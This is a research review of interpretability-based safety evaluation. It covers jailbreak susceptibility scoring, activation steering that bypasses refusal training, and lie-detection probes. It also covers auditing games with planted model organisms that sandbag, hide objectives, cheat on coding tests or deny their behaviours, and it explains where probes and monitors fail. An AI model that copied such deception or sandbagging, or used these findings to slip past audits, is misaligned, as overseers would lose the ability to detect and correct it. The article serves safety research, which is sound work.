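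The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap, who did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. This required no labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

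An evaluator with labelled data would therefore normally score prompts better by training a classifier. Neurons could still help detect a kind of harm for which nobody has collected examples, although detecting harmful text is different from predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed. The study's other uses of neurons are closer to diagnosis. Shone and Dunlap compare the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original, which could help an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

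They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models score lower on tests of that knowledge, as expected if the training had worked. Their analysis of the neurons suggested that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Test scores alone don't show this difference.

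## Rating a whole model from its internals

A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a safety rating for each version as a whole, rather than for individual prompts. An internal score could in principle provide this much faster than red-teaming, because the model doesn't have to write any answers. Some methods only record activations and compare them across models. Others alter the activations or weights and measure how easily the model starts to give harmful answers. Both kinds should be compared with the quick and easy alternative of sending the model a few dozen harmful requests and reading its answers.

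### Comparing paths through activation space

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by running them on four kinds of prewritten conversation: ordinary chats, multi-turn jailbreaks, the same jailbreaks with the assistant's answers replaced by refusals, and conversations that repeat the harmful request openly. Just before each of the assistant's turns, the researchers record the activations at the last token and average them separately over the lower, middle and upper layers. The averages from successive turns form a path through activation space for each conversation.

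The ordinary chats define a normal region of that space. At every step of a path, the researchers compute the angle between the direction of movement and the direction that leads straight out of the normal region, so a small angle means that the conversation is moving away from normal. They then cut the paths into slices and measure how much the angles differ between two kinds of conversation in each slice. Writing D for this difference, the safety score is

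score = ½ × D(jailbreak, ordinary)/D(open request, ordinary) + ½ × min D(jailbreak, refused)/max D(jailbreak, refused)

where the first fraction uses totals over all slices, and the second compares the slice with the smallest difference to the slice with the largest. The first fraction is high if the model's activations react to a disguised request about as strongly as to an open one. The second is high if the jailbreak stays distinguishable from its refused version throughout the conversation.

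Lin and colleagues ranked more than 40 models and compared their ranking with one from 21 red-teaming protocols, which included over 7,000 test cases. They report that the two rankings agree strongly, though somewhat less as more models are compared. Their method used less than 1 percent of the tokens and running time of red-teaming.

The token figure overstates the saving, because it counts a whole pass through the model as one token. The method also reuses existing attacks, while the red-teaming pipeline had to write new ones. The method still saves time.

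The ranking is less stable than the reported agreement suggests. When Lin and colleagues switched to a different set of jailbreak conversations, the average Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.54, which means that about 23 percent of model pairs swapped order. The ranking may be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between two similar versions.

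The paper's appendix also contains cases where the internal score disagrees with the attack results. It lists what appear to be the two fractions of the score for each model, along with that model's results on each protocol. Of three Llama models, the one that resisted attacks best has by far the lowest internal score. Averaging the protocol results, where higher is safer, gives 87 for Llama-3-8B, which has an internal score of 0.16. Llama-2-13B averages 83 and has an internal score of 1.08, and Llama-2-7B averages 79 and has an internal score of 0.57.

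Li and colleagues reimplemented N-GLARE as a baseline and got an AUROC of only 0.24 to 0.53 in four cases. They used it to score individual items, so this isn't a failed replication. A measure that is useless for single prompts could still rank models when averaged over many. But the result does suggest that a developer whose model gets a poor score can't use the same method to find the prompts responsible.

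Lin and colleagues also suggest using the score as an early warning during training. During fine-tuning meant to make a model safer, the difference between jailbreaks and their refused versions changed before the refusal rate did in 74 percent of runs. But it changed before the share of unsafe answers did in only 45 percent of runs, and after it in 48 percent.

### Counting words of danger before the answer

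*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) proposes JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), which is easier to interpret. It uses the "Jacobian lens", a technique that estimates which words an activation makes a model ready to say later. At the last token of a prompt, JADR takes the top 100 words at each layer and counts how many are on a fixed list of 170 terms related to refusal, risk and illegality. The prompt's score is the sum of these counts over all layers.

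A model's rating, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC with which these scores separate 313 harmful requests from 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. Prosvirnin and colleagues also had each model answer the harmful requests. An automated judge scored the answers, and a text-matching rule counted the refusals.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
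| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0.0% |

The rating clearly identifies the sabotaged model in the bottom row, but a handful of harmful questions would also identify it. The top four models have almost identical ratings, although their share of harmful answers ranges from 2 to 35 percent. Judging errors probably explain part of that range. The model with extra safety training typically says that a request is illegal and then offers a safe alternative. The judge may have classified these answers as harmful, and the text-matching rule didn't recognise them as refusals.

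Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the sabotaged model no longer distinguishes dangerous requests well internally. It seems at least as likely that the model still recognizes these requests but has lost the ability to refuse them. The study's word list includes the vocabulary of refusal, and a model that can't refuse would probably produce few of those words internally. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so the count could be low even if the model still recognizes harmful requests.

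One intended use of JADR is to check whether quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, has damaged its safety. Here again, the rating did not match the model's behaviour. When the researchers compressed Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its SafetyAUC fell by 0.041, the largest drop of any model, but its share of harmful answers also fell, from 20.4 to 18.8 percent. Prosvirnin and colleagues, whose tests included no jailbreaks, sensibly present a good rating as a reason to proceed to red-teaming rather than as proof that a model is safe.

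### What a few dozen answers can tell

An evaluator may not need activations to rate a model. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks from how closely its answers resemble those of models already tested. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and use the distances between these vectors to map 82 models from 24 providers. They then predict a new model's attack success rate from the rates of its neighbours on the map. Because the method needs only text, it works on proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

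One test used 50 prompts per model, about 2 percent of the full set of 2,622, to identify the most susceptible quarter of models. Combining the map with each model's success rate on those 50 prompts gave an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. The map alone reached 0.87. Harmless prompts could place a model on the map about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts.

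With 50 prompts, much of the combined method's performance came from simply counting successes, which received 84 percent of the weight, compared with 17 percent with one prompt. The map therefore helps mainly when an evaluator can run at most five prompts. Helm and colleagues mostly relied on a crude judge that counted an answer as a success if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases, although a language-model judge ranked the models similarly.

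Lin and colleagues measured their savings against full red-teaming with thousands of test cases, but a developer in a hurry would more likely send fifty prompts. Internal scores would find it much harder to improve on that. The exception is when the output would be illegal to produce, because evaluators then can't ask the model for samples. *Evaluation without Generation* considers one such case, how platforms could check whether someone has fine-tuned an open model to produce child sexual abuse material. The evidence there has to come from the model's weights or activations.

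Success rates are also limited, because they can't distinguish between models that refuse everything. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that refused all 100 harmful requests when they always wrote the most probable next word. They then explored other likely continuations and added up the probability of those that turned harmful. The total was 0.4 percent for the two Qwen models and 21 percent for Mistral 7B. An evaluator can get these numbers from output probabilities, without reading activations.

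Judged by their hidden risk, both Qwen models looked much safer than Mistral on plain requests, but they were slightly worse under jailbreaks. With the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates for each request, the probability of a harmful continuation rose to about 91 percent for both Qwen models and 78 percent for Mistral.

### Models built to pass

None of these methods change the model. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor must also test the model while altering its internals, because a model that refuses every test prompt could comply after one small internal change. To prove that such a model can exist, they trained three, starting from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each kept refusing harmful requests in normal use but was trained to answer them when a particular small vector was added to its activations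 at a middle layer.

In ordinary tests, the altered models looked like the originals. They gave no more harmful answers to plain harmful requests and were about as willing to answer harmless ones. On 15 simple jailbreak prompts, the altered Llama gave 5 harmful answers while the original gave none, but the altered Gemma did slightly better than its original. A probe that Jiang and colleagues had trained on the original models to tell refusals from harmful answers worked equally well on the altered ones, with an AUROC very close to 1.

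The researchers then searched for perturbations that would make each model comply. The search could use perturbations as large as the trained vector but was not given that vector's direction. As a control, the researchers applied random perturbations of the same size. If those had also worked, the models would merely have been sensitive to noise. Each cell in the table gives the original model's result, then the altered model's.

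| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no perturbation | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful answers, optimised perturbation | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful answers, random perturbation | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Harmful fine-tuning steps until 80% of answers are harmful | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

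The *Latent Vulnerability Score* measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of internal pushing. A separate model rates how harmless the answer is before and after the perturbation. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score for one prompt is

LVS = max(0, harmlessness before − harmlessness after)/log(1 + size of perturbation)

and a model's score is the median over all prompts. In an invented example, if a perturbation of size 19 lowers the harmlessness rating from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 1.5/log(20), or about 0.5.

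Despite its name, this score can't rank unrelated models. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no safety left to lose. Models also differ in the typical size of their activations, so Jiang and colleagues compare scores only between an altered model and its own original. Even then, the difference for Qwen was too uncertain to rule out zero, and the harmful-answer rates are the better evidence.

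The experiment establishes that a model can pass these tests and still be fragile. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that an audit must intervene on a model, not only observe it, but their own measurements weaken that conclusion. The probe read activations while the model was writing its answer, when a model that is refusing would naturally show signs of refusal. They also measured middle-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, along the line from the original model's activations to those of an openly harmful model. The altered models were almost as far from the original along that line as the harmful model was. Jiang and colleagues point out that they needed the harmful model to find the line, but an auditor with the original model could at least have noticed that the activations had changed.

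### The same tests on released models

Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models like theirs. They ran similar tests on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests. They searched for a perturbation and also steered each model along its own refusal direction, towards answering.

| Model | No perturbation | Optimised perturbation | Random control | Steering | Random control |
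|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B with hardened representations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (safety training undone) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Of the four safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5 7B responded clearly more to a targeted change than to a random one. It answered 16 of the 60 requests under targeted steering, compared with 8 under the random control. None of the four was nearly as fragile as the models Jiang and colleagues had built.

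The models rank in nearly the same order in the column without any perturbation as they do under the interventions. Dolphin answered most harmful requests and Qwen2.5 answered some, and these two models also gave way most under the interventions. Five models are far too few to settle the question, but for this set, an auditor would have learned little more about which models were weakest by intervening on their internals.

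These tests also covered only a middle layer. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the layer most vulnerable to perturbation can change after training meant to make a model more robust. An auditor who checks the same layer before and after such training could conclude that a weakness is gone when it has moved to another layer. The hardened Llama's row of zeros may therefore partly reflect Jiang and colleagues' choice of layer.

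Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used stronger steering and found much larger effects. They audited eight open models with two steering methods that find a direction associated with jailbreaking and add it to the activations. Universal Steering changes every layer, while Representation Engineering changes only the layers it identifies as most influential. For each model and method, the researchers adjusted the steering strength on ten practice requests to get as many harmful answers as possible, then ran 100 test requests.

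| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (4-bit) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Model size doesn't explain the results. The larger model was more vulnerable to both methods in the Llama and Qwen families, and less vulnerable to both in the GPT-oss family. In the Phi family, Universal Steering makes the larger model look much more vulnerable than the smaller one, but Representation Engineering makes it look perfectly safe.

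Disagreement this large is a serious problem for using these percentages as ratings. An auditor who used only Universal Steering would have passed the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model because it answered 1 percent of the requests, although the other method made it answer two thirds of them. A low percentage may mean only that the method found a poor direction for that model. The zeros for GPT-oss-120B are ambiguous in the same way. Over the range of strengths that Agarwal and colleagues searched, the model went from refusing to producing gibberish, and they found no setting in between to use on the test requests.

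The high numbers should also be read with caution. The researchers tuned the strength separately for each model, so the percentages don't measure how large a push each model could withstand, which is what "robust" suggests. The paper reports no random control like the one Jiang and colleagues used. Grok-4 both wrote the requests and judged the answers, and its standard for compliance was sometimes low. For example, it accepted as compliant an answer from Qwen3-0.6B about counterfeiting money whose first step was to use a fake bill.

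### Attackers who have only prompts

The objection that most attackers can't touch a model's activations doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can steer or fine-tune the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steering across many behaviours, found that simple arithmetic on the activations was enough to bypass safety training. It concludes that developers need to secure both the weights and any interface that exposes activations.

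But if the weights are public, the audit's result is usually known beforehand. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from 13 open models by editing their weights. In Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning test, the altered models failed after 5 steps, while the safety-trained originals failed after 10 to 25. That difference helps detect tampering, but it would hardly matter to an attacker, who can easily run 25 steps. Internal tests of open models are most informative when a developer claims that a model resists such changes, because that claim could well be false.

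How much internal fragility matters is an open question for a model that people can reach only through prompts, and there are reasons to expect it to be only loosely related to the model's vulnerability to those prompts. A prompt can produce only some of the activations that a direct change can, so an optimised perturbation may put the model in a state that no text would cause. A small perturbation also leaves the activations close to where they started. Jiang and colleagues changed activation vectors by 6 percent of their length, which turns a vector by at most 3.4 degrees, a cosine distance of about 0.002. The mildest attacks that Liu and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B had an average distance of 0.09. The models and layers differ, and later layers can amplify a small change, but wrappers evidently move activations well beyond the range that such a test explores. A model could therefore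 pass the test and still be vulnerable to an ordinary jailbreak.

Jiang and colleagues did find that, in one model, a weakness created in the activations could also be reached through text. They ran an optimised-suffix attack with the same settings on the original and altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B. It succeeded on 13 of 25 requests for the altered model and 4 of 25 for the original. In the runs that reached the attack's target, it took a median of 21 steps on the altered model and 166 on the original. The attack itself needs access to the weights, though, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that an attacker could exploit the weakness by prompting alone.

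The broadest evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), which tested methods for removing harmful capabilities from models. Tampering here means changing a model's activations or weights. The study found that the success of tampering attacks helped to predict the success of held-out input attacks. The predictions were conservative, as an evaluator would want, in that they tended to overstate how well the input attacks would do. The study also found that even defences designed to resist tampering were easy to undo.

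However, its models differ from those that most jailbreaks target. Developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge from them, so both kinds of attack were attempts to recover hidden knowledge. A normal chat model still has the knowledge but declines to share it, and a wrapper can work by changing how the model interprets the request. To test whether the prediction holds for normal chat models, researchers would need to measure internal fragility in many of them, and how hard each one is to jailbreak with prompts alone. They would also have to show that fragility predicts this difficulty better than the model's answers to a few dozen harmful requests do.

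## Auditing exercises with a known answer

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may have no problem, or the auditor may have missed one. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by planting a problem. They train or instruct a model to lie, pursue a secret goal or underperform on tests, and then see whether auditors who don't know what the problem is can find it. They call a model trained this way a *model organism*.

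Most of these exercises concern deception, which should suit internal methods better than jailbreaks do. A jailbroken model writes out its harmful answer, so a judge can find the evidence in the text. But a model that falsely denies having a secret goal may write the same words as a model that has none. Detecting such lies wouldn't show that internal methods help with jailbreaks, but it would be a bad sign if they did no better here than methods that read only the text.

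### Detecting lies with probes

Many lie-detecting probes follow a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They gave a model factual statements along with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

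Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also tested whether such probes work when the lying comes from training. They altered two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to make 13 versions, which have seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing citations or secretly assuming that the user is a woman. Each version mentions its behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance is 0.5.

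The earlier probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on models told to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language-model judge that read both the reasoning and the answer scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from the reasoning, which favoured the judge. The earlier probe's AUROC fell less than its accuracy, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fitted. Jailbreak probes have the same problem with new attacks.

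Probes work considerably better with better training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half containing a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on eight models with hidden behaviours, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, asking each model about goals it did and didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for a model that underperforms at maths.

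An evaluator may not need activations in this setting. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the probe. They say that black-box monitors fail by design here, but that is true only of monitors that read nothing beyond the transcript.

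The eighth model also shows that a probe can reveal a hidden behavior only if someone finds an input that triggers it, as with the hidden triggers in Srivastava's theorems. When the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computing hardware towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of these denials at a false positive rate of 2 percent. When the prompt described a free-tier user, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. An auditor who tested only the free tier would have missed the problem even with the probe.

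Probes did have an advantage in monitoring agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave some agents a hidden second task and tried to detect the steps that served it. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, which read the agent's actions. On another set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1 percent. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than a text monitor. However, the text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning, and the researchers left several leading commercial models out of the main comparison because their providers blocked too many requests.

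Other direct comparisons have given mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, including a 2025 benchmark by Parrack and colleagues that measured what internal access adds to a text monitor.

### One detector for every kind of lie

A probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. The best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Picking the best probe for each type of deception raised the gain to 0.108, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that an evaluator who knew the type of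 deception in advance could achieve a similar gain.

Lie detectors that don't use activations can also generalize poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to say whether they had lied in a conversation. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Larger models that were prompted but not trained for the task often did better. The trained detectors seemed to learn what each kind of lie looks like, much as Kirch and colleagues' jailbreak probes seemed to learn particular attacks.

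Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a competition organised with the National Deep Inference Fabric, was a broader comparison of lie detection with and without access to a model's internals. In July 2026, 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters from three families. In one track, teams could question the suspect model and use a small trusted model as a judge. In the other, they could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

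EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks for most of the month, had not expected text-only detection to work so well. In its text method, the judge first answers the question itself and lists the factual claims in the suspect's reply, then says whether the reply is deceptive. The table shows the published AUROCs for each validation set, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families.

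| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text-only judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internal access | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Internal access added about 0.02, and not all of that came from activations. EleutherAI's second method prompted the suspect model to assess its own conversation, then measured the probabilities of its answer. The method used a probe only when the conversation involved software tools and contained no factual claims that the judge could check. On the last day, another team overtook EleutherAI with about 0.95 using text alone and 0.97 with internal access, also a difference of about 0.02. The final ranking depended on test data that the organisers had not yet released.

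After the competition, EleutherAI ran its five remaining probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one. An evaluator who didn't know whether a probe worked on their data could be worse off with it than without it.

The text judge also had an advantage that it might not have elsewhere. Most of the lies in the competition's practice data were about facts, such as the capital of Honduras, which a judge can check from its own knowledge. To measure how much this knowledge helps, EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model could answer, and paired each one with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Judges could partly tell which replies were false (AUROC 0.66 to 0.76), apparently because language models tend to know the same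 things. This shared knowledge wouldn't help a judge detect a lie about the suspect model's own goals.

### Teams of human auditors

In these tests the auditor knew what to look for. Auditing games are harder because the auditors have to work out what is wrong, or whether anything is. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated scorers used in training, and to refuse to admit it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) notes that the team that failed was the only one limited to black-box access. A single team's failure can't separate the effect of access from the team's skill or luck, although it is often taken as evidence for internal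 methods.

The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Sandbagging also matters for jailbreak testing, because a model that deliberately answered badly would look safe to any judge that counts only correct, usable answers. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but two of those three had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

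An auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The percentages in the table are the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
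| Cedar | Underperformed on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They concluded from the first phase that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. It had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so its mistakes looked natural. The auditors were suspicious of Yew partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

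There was no separate text-only team, but the auditors had relied mainly on text. Taylor and colleagues think the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tasks, but the team didn't act on them because it couldn't be sure that the probes measured deception. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and Oak's probe had failed a validation check.

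Training worked better than any other method. The auditors fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on that test improved. This identified Cedar as sandbagging. Later analysis found that it would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. Some harmless models improved too, Baobab by 10 points on one test, so a higher score wasn't proof of sandbagging. The method's success again supports giving auditors wider access to models, but it isn't evidence that interpretability helps.

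### Automated auditors

An auditing game with a handful of models and one or a few teams can't measure how much each tool contributes. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. These models cover 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

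With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. It did no better with any of three other text tools, which let it continue raw text, have the model write the user's next message, or set the start of the model's answer. But when a second language model generated many varied inputs for the same tools, success rose to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent, the three best results in the study.

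The internal tools included steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. How much they helped depended on how the target model was trained. They helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The agent's average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned the behaviour from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The average gain across the four kinds of model was about zero.

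No tool, including the text tools, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Still, the results support using a limited budget to try a wider range of prompts, which is also how automated red-teaming finds jailbreaks.

### Why a useful signal may not help

Some internal tools exposed relevant evidence. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the text tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs each.

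More often, evidence that looked useful on its own didn't improve the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it. The simplest is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it.

A tool can also take the agent's time away from more useful work. Steering a model towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was 22.3 percent, well below its rate with chat alone. A text tool that supplied summaries of earlier test conversations caused a similar problem. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

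The third difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The clue is obvious to someone who already knows the answer, so demonstrating a tool on a known problem can make the tool look more useful than it is.

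The human auditors of Cedar had a similar problem, because they had a correct signal but couldn't tell that it was correct. Auditors need to know a tool's false positive rate on models like the one under audit before they can rely on its alarms. This rate is easier to measure for jailbreaks, because an evaluator can check an internal warning by trying the prompt and reading the answer.

### Planted and natural problems

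Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations in ways that researchers can often read, especially if they have the original model for comparison, as Shone and Dunlap did in their study of neurons. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. Tests of lie detectors are also biased towards lies that some method has already exposed, because researchers can label a statement as a lie only if they can show that the model believes the contrary.

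Other features make planted problems harder to find. Cedar was trained directly to imitate a weaker model, so it never had to reason about when to underperform. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might have to work this out in writing, where a monitor could read it. AuditBench's models were also trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault wouldn't have had this training.

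The model may also have learned a reflex, with no internal record of deceiving anyone. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. If a model has no hidden belief, a lie detector that finds nothing is working correctly. A missing belief may explain the low score on the maths model in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, where the AUROC for the model's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of it underperforming.

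The training method can also change which tools appear to work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published models that followed a secret decision rule. The original training had taught these models to answer only yes or no and damaged their ability to hold a conversation. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into words, became more useful the more a model's general abilities recovered with the new training. Earlier tests on the damaged models had probably understated the tool's value.

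Wang and colleagues trained 163 models with a medical bias related to the patient's race, gender or age, and had an AI agent look for it. All three internal tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without internal tools, the agent succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a rank correlation of 0.79). Being closer to a normal model made the bias easier to see in some cases and harder in others. An internal tool revealed more about the racially biased models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender-biased models that were better at conversation.

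## Internal methods on frontier models before and after release

Exercises with planted problems can't show whether internal methods find problems in a model that nobody has tampered with, but developers have begun to use these methods on the models they sell. Before release, researchers read a model's activations to look for faults and explain strange behaviour. After release, developers run probes on live conversations to catch jailbreaks. Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about pre-release audits, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published tests of their jailbreak filters.

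### Turning activations into text and back

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance, which is little help to an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that needs no question. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average of

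‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The verbaliser can do well only if its text carries much of the information in the activation. The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the guesses recover, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage. The explanations may therefore reflect Opus's assumptions about how models think. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two models don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

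The explanations contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input, because there is no reference against which to check claims about the model's suspicions or intentions.

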